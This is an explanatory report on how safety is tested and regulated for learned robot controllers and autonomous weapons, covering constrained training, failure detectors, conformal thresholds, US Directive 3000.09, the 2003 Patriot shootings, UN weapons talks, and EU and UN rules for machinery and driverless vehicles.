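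The same research proposes robot constitutions, which are rules in ordinary language that a model applies when it judges an action. The best-known earlier example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. Google DeepMind's researchers use software to generate rules for a particular setting and then amend them. The amendments increased agreement with people's judgements for both human-written and generated constitutions.

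Engineers can give a robot written rules without defining "sharp" in pixels, because the network interprets the word. But nobody can prove that the robot will follow the rules, because that depends on the network's interpretation. For example, a rule against carrying blades near children fails if the network mistakes a knife for a spatula.

ASIMOV scores are useful evidence about whether a model recognises a hazard in a description or picture, but they do not establish that the arm will then move safely. The model's judgement has to alter the movement, and Fei and colleagues found models that carried on with the old task when the instruction changed. The arm also has to carry out the chosen action. A robot could correctly decide to set a knife down out of reach and then drop it. In the RoboColosseum trials, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are among the most capable general models,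 made more progress on average than the specialised models they faced but still failed at most tasks. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes separate low-level systems, for example to avoid collisions, so its developers do not rely only on the model giving good answers.

### Training with safety constraints

Developers can try to put safety into the training itself. They assign a cost C to unsafe events, such as hitting furniture, and look for the weights that earn the highest average reward R while keeping the average cost below a limit d:

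maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The usual method turns the limit d on average cost E[C] into a penalty. It maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where R is the reward, and raises λ while the average cost exceeds d. SafeVLA (2025) trains vision-language-action models with safety constraints and has become the standard baseline for comparison.

Limiting the average cost is a weak form of safety because, with d equal to 1, a robot may have a cost of 0 in 99 runs and 100 in the next. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that penalties of this kind often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its method trains a second network to estimate from images whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Training rewards progress on the task when it can, but only recovery when the robot is near danger. On five benchmarks, this cut the total safety cost by 57 per cent on average and raised the success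 rate by 13 percentage points over SafeVLA.

That is a large improvement, and it shows that safety and usefulness need not always conflict, but 43 per cent of the cost remains. Like Sha's Simplex architecture, the method depends on whether a state is recoverable, but it uses a network's estimate where Simplex uses an answer verified by engineers. The second network learned from safety scores supplied by a vision-language model, so any hazard that model overlooks may never enter the training. *VLSA* (2025) argues that such training sets no hard limit while the robot is running, and proposes a separate layer to enforce one.

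### Detectors that look inside the network

Each time a vision-language-action model predicts a robot's movement, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, which may contain signs of a coming failure before anyone can see that something is wrong. Researchers train small detectors to find these signs. According to *VLA-Scope* (2026), *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on these numbers from successful and failed runs. The network then outputs a failure score at every moment of a new run.

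*VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure. It takes the numbers z from the network's last layer and measures how far they lie from their average μ in the training data:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ records how much the numbers normally vary, so a deviation counts for more if it is unusual. The detector also compares successive predictions. When π₀ predicts 50 actions and the robot carries out five, the other 45 overlap with the next prediction. A large difference between the two where they overlap suggests that the model is no longer producing a consistent course of action.

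It would also help to know what is going wrong, because a slipping grip and a wrong object call for different responses. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested detectors that identify the type of failure. On real robots, they were right in 54 to 57 per cent of cases on familiar tasks and 13 to 22 per cent on unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give 20 per cent. In simulation, where guessing would give 14 per cent, they were right in 25 to 40 per cent of cases on familiar tasks and 17 to 30 per cent on unfamiliar ones. Identifying the type of failure is harder than detecting that one has occurred, so these figures don't show how well a simple alarm would work. But on a new task, a robot that relied on such a detector to choose its fallback action would do little better than choosing at random.

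### What a conformal guarantee covers

A detector outputs a score, and the robot stops when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing this threshold with a guarantee.

In the simplest form of the method, engineers record n successful runs that they did not use to train the detector, and note the highest failure score in each. They choose α, the share of successful runs in which they will accept a false alarm, and set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and α at 5 per cent, k is 95. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only a score in the top five places exceeds the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. This limit holds however the network or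 the detector works, so the method suits networks that nobody can verify.

The guarantee is only that, on average, the robot will stop needlessly in no more than a share α of successful runs like those in the calibration set. It does not limit the number of failures that the detector misses. A detector whose score never changed would satisfy the guarantee without ever raising an alarm. If α is 5 per cent, a robot that completes 200 tasks a day may still stop needlessly ten times a day.

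Engineers could instead calibrate on failed runs to limit the share of missed failures. They would need many failures, of the same kinds and proportions as the robot will have in use. Collecting these is tedious for failures such as dropped cubes, and nobody would try it for accidents with knives.

Neither guarantee holds once new runs stop resembling the old ones. A new task, a moved camera or a worn gripper can cause this. Retraining the network can too, because it changes the internal numbers that the detector uses as input. *FailureSpot* sets its threshold with successful runs of familiar tasks and then evaluates the detector on unfamiliar ones. This is a fair experiment, but the formal guarantee does not cover the results. SAFE-CAST, a later version of *SAFE*, adds deliberately altered images and instructions to the calibration, which should help with changes that its developers anticipated.

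Most of these detectors also predict whether the task will fail. The robot that brings the scissors to a toddler is completing its task, so the failure score may stay low throughout.

### Would a more capable robot have fewer accidents?

There is still a good argument for broad training. No engineer can list every hazard in a home, but a robot that has learned what bleach, toddlers and stairs are can respond sensibly to a combination that nobody wrote a rule for. A model trained on a wide range of human behaviour might well have predicted that the pedestrian in Tempe would cross the road. Google DeepMind's approach relies partly on this kind of reasoning. The tests by Fei and colleagues lend the argument some support, since models with more varied training were generally more robust.

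Critics can reply that a model may be good at one task and bad at another. Given the same demonstrations, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but placed the marker in 88 per cent of trials. Nobody could have predicted these results from the models' general ability. Owners will also give a more capable robot more dangerous jobs, such as carrying boiling water if it rarely drops things. They will supervise it less, too, as Uber did when it removed the second employee from its cars.

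The developers are probably right that a robot has to recognise a child to be safe around one. But none of these benchmarks measures injuries per hour of work, so they can't show whether the robots injure fewer people as they improve. Counting injuries is feasible. By the formula used for Waymo's miles, a fleet would need 30,000 hours without an injury to show a rate below one in 10,000 hours, and a thousand robots working two hours a day would reach that total in 15 days. The result would apply only to the set of weights tested, in homes like those in the trial. If the families kept their kitchen knives locked away during the trial, for example, the result would not show whether the robots could handle knives safely.

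## Autonomous weapons: testing rules in the US military

The US Department of Defense requires its staff to verify, validate and realistically test every autonomous weapon before troops use it. It first made this rule in 2012, when nobody had a settled method for verifying such software, and the 2023 version still lists developing new methods among officials' duties. Enemies also try to make these weapons fail, a difficulty that taxis and household robots rarely face.

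### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards a tank a soldier selected is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance.

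The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could in principle exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, though people often assume it does.

Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get operator input. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, points out that the directive's previous version used "ensure" where this one uses "provide sufficient confidence". The new wording is softer but more accurately reflects what trials can establish.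 It is also vague. The directive gives no maximum error rate and leaves a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same results.

The limits on time and area are the easiest part to verify, because a few lines of hand-written code can enforce them, as with the robot waiter's speed cap. If a drone covers at most 120 kilometres an hour and its software ends the mission after 20 minutes, it cannot get more than 40 kilometres from its launch point, even if the enemy jams its satellite navigation. Enforcing a tighter boundary, such as the edge of a village, requires knowing the drone's position accurately, which jamming can prevent. The drone also needs a safe way to end the mission when its time runs out, because it will come down carrying explosives.

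Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack do not need this review if they fire only at objects and an operator supervises them, but they still need testing. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, and a Pentagon official asked about this in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons.

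### Retesting after a change

After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, any change to it requires new verification and testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. A change that takes the weapon outside its original approval, such as a substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets, also requires a new senior review. In principle, these rules address Tikhanychev's complaint that safety methods assume the program will not change.

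Part of the procedure suits hand-written software better than neural networks. Testers must look for new "operating states" and for changes in how the weapon moves from one state to another. Suppose a drone's states are search, track, attack and return. Retraining its vision network may change which vehicles the drone attacks without changing these states or the transitions between them. The directive also tells testers to look for "other relevant changes", which would cover this, but testers of a learned controller have to rely mostly on that phrase.

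The directive's section on testing has no separate rule for weapons that learn in the field. Read strictly, it would require new tests each time a weapon learned something, so in practice a weapon could learn between missions but not during them.

It also requires a demonstration that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming conflicts with the demand for retesting, because each new version weakens the evidence from earlier trials, as it did for Waymo's fleet. If a full retest takes three weeks and the enemy changes its camouflage every week, troops must use either an outdated version or one that nobody has fully tested.

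### What testers can deliver

In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a report on how the Air Force tests systems that contain AI. It found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for this and recommended putting a senior leader in charge of creating one. That finding is now dated, and the Pentagon's independent test office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in late 2024. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office cut to about half its size.

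In 2026, the US government was still waiting for standardised methods of testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit them. It also called for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and for research into making AI more reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is hard for a robot to do.

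The same memorandum ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), so the update was due in early September. The Pentagon had not published the update by late September, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 'AI 무기 안전장치'…유엔 자율무기 규제 '후퇴' 논란*.

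An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives a rare view of actual projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, when a team may not yet have planned its monitoring. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. The division that helps teams follow the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. The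 Vanguard USA's *GAO*, which summarises other coverage of the report, adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April.

More staff would not reduce the number of trials needed. By the formula used for Waymo's miles, it takes about 3,000 trial attacks without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon chooses a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, normally destroys itself when it attacks, so most of the 3,000 trials would have to be dry runs or simulations.

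Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants faster approvals. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and officials will grant interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible when the conditions are the same. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay, which is fair because a base without a working defence may lose people to the next drone attack.

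Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which its planners want in initial operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Senate proposal for a similar command would give it authority to run its own operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The armed services already test their own weapons, but the command's tests would give the diminished independent test office more to oversee.

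### Why past trials mislead against an adversary

A trial measures an average. If situations of type i make up a share pᵢ of the trials and the weapon errs in a fraction fᵢ of them, the measured error rate is

p₁·f₁ + p₂·f₂ + p₃·f₃ + …

In a war, the enemy can choose which situations an autonomous weapon meets most often, and can use this to exploit its weaknesses. The mix of situations a self-driving taxi meets changes slowly, and nobody rearranges the streets to make it fail.

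Suppose a drone that hunts rocket launchers makes 1,000 trial passes over vehicles. In 20 of them the vehicle is a lorry loaded with long pipes, and the drone mistakes 10 of these lorries for launchers. It makes no other errors, so its measured error rate is 1 per cent. An enemy who watches what the drones attack may notice this and tie pipes to every abandoned lorry in the area. The drones would then mistake half the lorries they inspect for launchers, although their software has not changed and the trial was conducted honestly.

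If the developers retrain the network to ignore lorries with pipes, the enemy can disguise its real launchers as lorries with pipes. The retrained network also has no combat record. Testers could allow for this by reporting the worst error rate for any type of situation instead of the average, but they can only include types they have thought of, and an adversary will look for ones they missed.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

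The best-documented deaths from automated engagement involve Patriot, an older American air-defence system with no neural network. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

British investigators found that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were too broad, and the aircraft's identification signal was not working. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that Patriot's operation was largely automatic. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles.

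That imbalance means even a low error rate can endanger friendly crews. Suppose a system detects every missile but mislabels one in 10,000 friendly flights as a missile. With ten missiles and 20,000 friendly flights, it would raise about twelve alarms, and an operator who trusted them all would fire on about two friendly aircraft. An exercise with 1,000 friendly flights would have a 90 per cent chance of revealing no such error.

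Patriot's crews supervised the system, but they could exercise little judgment with a minute to decide and the software's label as their main evidence. Unlike the operator in Tempe, who failed because she was not watching, they were watching and followed the software.

A system like Patriot would probably still be exempt from senior review under the 2023 directive, because it defends people against sudden attack and an operator supervises it. The exemption makes sense because an incoming missile leaves no time for long deliberation. But these deaths occurred during supervised defence, so the exemption does not show that this kind of autonomy is safe.

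Offensive targeting can be just as hurried. Segye Ilbo, citing the Washington Post, reported that the US military used Anthropic's AI to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many people can check targets at the same time, so the checks were not necessarily superficial, but serious checks at that pace would need many reviewers.

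### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The United Nations did not confirm that the first killing by an autonomous weapon took place in Libya in 2020, although many articles claim it did. The claim comes from a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator.

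The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. It also did not establish that one had selected its own target in any particular attack, rather than just being able to. The word "remotely" could mean that people were steering. The manufacturer, STM, has denied that the drone attacks without an operator's decision, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. An autonomous attack may have taken place, but investigators could not tell from wreckage alone whether a person or the software had chosen the target. They would need the weapon's software settings or its logs.

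### Jamming, speed and the argument from unpredictability

The first practical argument for autonomy is that radio links can be jammed. A remotely piloted drone is useless if the enemy blocks its link, as both sides in Ukraine routinely do. Software on board can keep the drone on course after the link fails. If the operator has already picked the target, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and the argument for it is strong, because the drone would otherwise crash at random. Jamming is a weaker argument for letting the drone search for a new target. A jammed drone cannot follow the directive's instruction to ask an operator when in doubt, so in that case its only remaining option is to break off the attack.

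Speed is the other argument. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without publishing it. The doctrine says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

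The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It reasons from the law of war, which requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids them to launch an attack if they expect it to harm civilians out of proportion to its military value. The exact target, time and place of an autonomous weapon's strike depend on what its sensors encounter after launch, but commanders must still be able to foresee roughly what it will hit to make these legal judgments.

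Autonomous weapons are harder to predict than artillery, though their supporters can reply that artillery and frightened soldiers are unpredictable too. Gunners know how widely their shells scatter and can keep the whole pattern away from a hospital. Nobody knows the equivalent error pattern for a vision network facing disguises that its developers never saw. Predictability is also different from accuracy. A commander may be better able to obey the law with a weapon that misses one time in ten in a known way than with one that errs one time in a hundred for unknown reasons.

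The ICRC and the directive both rely on limits in time, area and type of target, so their positions are closer than they sound. Such limits can make a weapon's effects quite predictable even if nobody understands its neural network. This is possible for a weapon that attacks only warships in open sea for ten minutes, but not for one that searches a city for armed men for six hours.

### Anthropic's refusal

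In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Only the objection to weapons was about reliability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be vital for national defence, but argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for every lawful purpose. It argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to fight, within the law and its own rules.

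The Pentagon then blacklisted the company, and an appeals court had upheld this by 1 October, according to a headline on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). NSPM-11 generalized the principle by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy. But it also requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is close to what Amodei considered missing.

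A court ruling on whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier would not establish how often Claude would mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. The best general models failed most household tasks in the RoboColosseum trials, which gives Amodei's caution some indirect support, though moving objects around a kitchen is a different skill from recognising a target. The Pentagon has a fair point that a private company should not decide national policy through its terms of use, but this is less reassuring because the Pentagon has not published the thresholds its own directive calls for.

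### The UN talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In September 2026, diplomats in Geneva worked on a draft text. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays a Washington Post report in which three unnamed people said that US and Russian delegates had removed two provisions. One required weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, and the other required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. The US and Russian foreign ministries did not answer the newspaper's questions, so their reasons are unknown. The Post noted that the deleted provisions resemble those of Directive 3000.09. This suggests that the United States objects less to the standard than to an international obligation to meet it.

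The treaty's members met again in November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. On 21 November they agreed on a compromise, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once.

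If the experts restore the word "predictable", they will also have to define how to check it. A ban on unpredictable weapons needs an agreed way to measure how well people can foresee a weapon's effects when an enemy is deliberately doing the unexpected, and the Pentagon's own testers do not yet have one. A ban on weapons that target people directly could instead rely largely on a weapon's design and its list of targets.

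## European machinery law and the UN regulation on automated driving

From 20 January 2027, anyone who puts a new warehouse robot on the market in the European Union must comply with a new machinery law. A United Nations regulation on driverless vehicles should take effect the same month. Both require makers to demonstrate that their products are safe, but there is no settled way to do this for learned software. The machinery law limits what a learning machine may do, while the UN regulation relies more on examining the maker's processes.

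### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and covers machines from chainsaws to robot arms. It excludes weapons, machines designed for the military or police, and cars, which have their own approval rules. It also excludes household appliances covered by EU law on electrical products, so it may not cover some household robots.

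Most manufacturers assess their own machines. They check the machine against the safety requirements in an annex to the law, compile a technical file and attach the CE mark, which declares that the machine complies. The European Union explains in the law's preamble that manufacturers do the assessment because they know the design and production process best.

The annex has extra rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term the regulation does not define:

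- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions. The maker must ensure that these data last for a year, in case an authority asks for them.
- It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

If machine learning performs a safety function, an outside body may also have to assess it. Neither a machine nor its operator is allowed to change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, whether or not the machine uses machine learning.

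### A warehouse robot that learns new routes

Suppose a robot carries goods between shelves and packing stations at up to 2 metres per second. It records how long each aisle takes at each hour of the day and gradually switches to faster routes. Learning changes only this table of travel times. A laser scanner and a short hand-written routine stop the robot when anyone comes too close.

The duty to limit the robot's movement space is the easiest to meet. The maker lists the permitted aisles, and a few lines of code reject any route that includes any other aisle. Engineers can prove once that this check is correct, and the proof holds whatever the robot learns. The robot also needs 1.4 metres to brake from this speed on a good floor, by the earlier calculation. If its position estimate can be wrong by 10 centimetres, it must start braking 1.5 metres before any boundary it is heading straight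 towards.

The "defined task" is nearly as simple here, because the robot only carries things. For a robot that takes spoken instructions, the maker would have to define the task in words, and a rule such as "wipe tables" does not settle whether the robot may wipe a table while holding a knife.

The maker's risk assessment must also cover hazards that can be foreseen from how the machine is intended to evolve. For example, a robot might learn that the aisle past the canteen is empty all morning, and a whole fleet might then use it as the lunch break starts. Every robot would stay within its permitted space and every scanner would work, but people would have to walk through much denser traffic. A thoughtful engineer can foresee this and limit the number of robots per aisle. The ban on hazardous changes to settings applies whether or not anyone foresaw the hazard, so the safest design prevents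 the learning program from changing the speed limit or the scanner's stopping distance.

Records of a simple safety function take little storage. If the scanner routine makes ten decisions a second and each takes a kilobyte to store, a robot that works 16 hours a day fills about 210 gigabytes in a year. A camera that produces 5 megabytes a second would fill about 105 terabytes. A maker that uses a camera network for safety will therefore be tempted to store only the network's answers. Engineers could see from these that the network missed a person, but without the images they could hardly find out why. The duty to keep records may not cover the route learner, because choosing a faster aisle is not a safety function.

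The owner can correct the route learner by deleting the table and returning to the original routes. Correcting a neural network is much harder, because retraining it to fix one mistake can introduce others. The regulation does not specify whether stopping the machine counts as correcting it. If it does, nearly any robot with a working stop button complies. If makers must remove the faulty behaviour itself, the requirement that this be possible "at all times" is extremely hard to meet. Waymo needed weeks to distribute its school-bus fix, and its cars kept passing stopped buses afterwards.

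The robot must also work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. A fence is the simplest option, because people's safety then hardly depends on the routes the robot has learned.

Where relevant, a mobile robot also needs a remote supervision function, and must not run while that function is off. The supervisor may only stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position. The robot has to perform its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor gives an order, so a mistaken order to start cannot override the scanner. The Waymo car that sent a remote agent a question about a school bus had no such protection from a wrong answer. But under the annex, makers should also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", and one person probably could not watch fifty robots for a whole shift without it.

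This robot's learning system would probably not need an outside assessment, because it only picks routes and the scanner keeps people safe. If the maker replaced the scanner with a camera and a network that kept learning to recognise people, an outside body would have to assess that system. The rule therefore gives makers a good reason to use the design behind Auto GCAS, which puts a simple safeguard around a complex controller.

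### Does a frozen network evolve?

Many robots will use a neural network for safety, with weights that the manufacturer freezes before sale. An outside body has to assess such a network only if it counts as self-evolving. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) describes considerable debate over that term and argues that it covers more than many technologists might assume.

The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours a narrow reading that covers only software that changes by itself after sale. The preamble supports this reading by exempting software "incapable of learning or evolving". But the same sentence describes the exempt software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which does not fit a trained network well. The European Union also justifies outside assessment by the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and frozen networks depend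 on data and are just as opaque.

The broad reading makes more sense for safety. A network can miss a pedestrian even if it never changes after testing, unlike the robots Tikhanychev worried about. On the narrow reading, a maker could also avoid outside assessment by retraining the network at headquarters and sending it to the robots every month. The regulation's rules on "substantial modification" would not prevent this, because they apply only to changes the maker did not foresee or plan. The maker would still have to cover planned updates in its own risk assessment.

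Even an outside assessor may struggle with the technical file. If an authority needs the source code of the safety software to check compliance, the maker must provide either the code or its programming logic. The regulation defines source code as text that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". This definition fits the short program that runs a neural network but not the millions of weights that determine whether the network recognises a person. More usefully, for autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the file must describe the data and the testing where appropriate.

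Some requirements are absolute as written, such as "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". Nobody could prove this for a camera network in a busy warehouse. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, however, the regulation requires the maker to come as close to it as possible. A maker can therefore comply without showing that the requirement holds. This is realistic, but somebody has to determine what the state of the art is.

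### The AI Act hands machinery over

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, would have imposed a second set of requirements on robots whose safety depends on AI. In July 2026, the EU adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, under which only a few articles of the AI Act apply to such machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendments, reprinted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, do not change the Machinery Regulation's starting date of January 2027.

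Makers welcomed the change because they will no longer need two assessments. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that a typical small or medium-sized company will save up to €600,000 in the first year. This is an upper estimate from an interested party, but duplicate paperwork does little for safety. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI is increasingly used in place of mechanical safeguards, and that workers can die if it fails.

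The objection will be justified if the Commission is late or weakens the requirements. If it meets its deadline, machinery will get its AI rules no later than other products, because the AI Act's rules for high-risk products now start on the same day. For more than eighteen months before that day, robots can go on sale under the new Machinery Regulation without having to meet AI rules. According to the amendments' preamble, the delay is partly due to missing standards.

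### Standards for robots that move

EU safety laws are deliberately general and leave the details to technical standards. If a machine follows a "harmonised" standard, one whose reference the EU has published, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until harmonised standards appear, makers must assess risks by current technical standards and should also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

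The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has several relevant standards in force or in preparation.

| Standard | Robots covered | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published, revised in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition, revision unpublished |
| ISO 26058-1 | Industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
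| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively, including legged ones | Committee draft |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |

The gaps are largest for robots that walk. BSI, the British standards body, listed among the reasons for ISO 25785-1 that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around and that ISO 3691-4 excludes machines that balance actively. A study group at the engineers' association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stands stably by itself. The Machinery Regulation also requires machines to be "stable enough to avoid overturning", but a humanoid falls over when it loses power.

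ISO's draft standard 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should help, and European standards bodies plan to adopt it too. It covers only industrial workplaces, so it would not apply to a humanoid waiter. The waiter's maker would have to use the service-robot standard instead. iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2024) lists the revision of that standard as unpublished.

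These standards divide robots by how they move and where they work, but a maker of a learned safety function needs to know how many people the network is allowed to miss and in what light, how many test images are enough, and which tests engineers must repeat after retraining. An outside body can demand good evidence on all these points, but without agreed figures, two bodies may reach opposite verdicts on the same robot.

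### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The forum voted on two identical sets of rules because its members belong to two different treaties. Its officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

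A 1958 treaty allows a vehicle approved in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks. Its members include the EU countries, Japan and Britain, and the automated driving regulation under it is No. 185. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 treaty, which does not oblige countries to accept one another's approvals. They still have to turn the rules into national law, and at one meeting a delegate described a national version with additional, more detailed provisions (minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules).

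The rules have four main parts, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises:

1. The maker must run a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, approving changes and dealing with faults throughout the vehicle's life. Auditors examine it.
2. The maker must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible.
3. It must submit a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Waymo already uses.
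4. Once the vehicles are in service, it must monitor them and report on their safety.

The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. The January draft's safety standard, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft sets no single numerical threshold.

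This standard is stricter than average human driving. In Austin, five human drivers passed the same stopped school bus that the Waymo car passed, but a competent and careful driver would have waited. The standard also distinguishes the Cruise car's first impact, which a careful driver would probably not have avoided, from the dragging that followed.

The standard is harder to apply before any crash has happened. As with Waymo's comparisons, nobody has mileage figures for careful drivers alone, and the result of comparing a car with a computer model of a careful driver depends on the model. Track tests cannot establish that a car meets the standard either, because by the formula used for Waymo's miles, 300 test runs without a failure show only that the car fails in fewer than about 1 in 100 runs of that kind.

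In countries that approve vehicles before sale, a national authority judges the maker's evidence. Since approval in one country lets the maker sell in the others, a maker could apply wherever the authority is least demanding. A guidance document should make the judgements more consistent by explaining what evidence to expect. It was still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) described it, and it adds no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a separate UN working group on AI in vehicles was still writing terms and definitions in the autumn.

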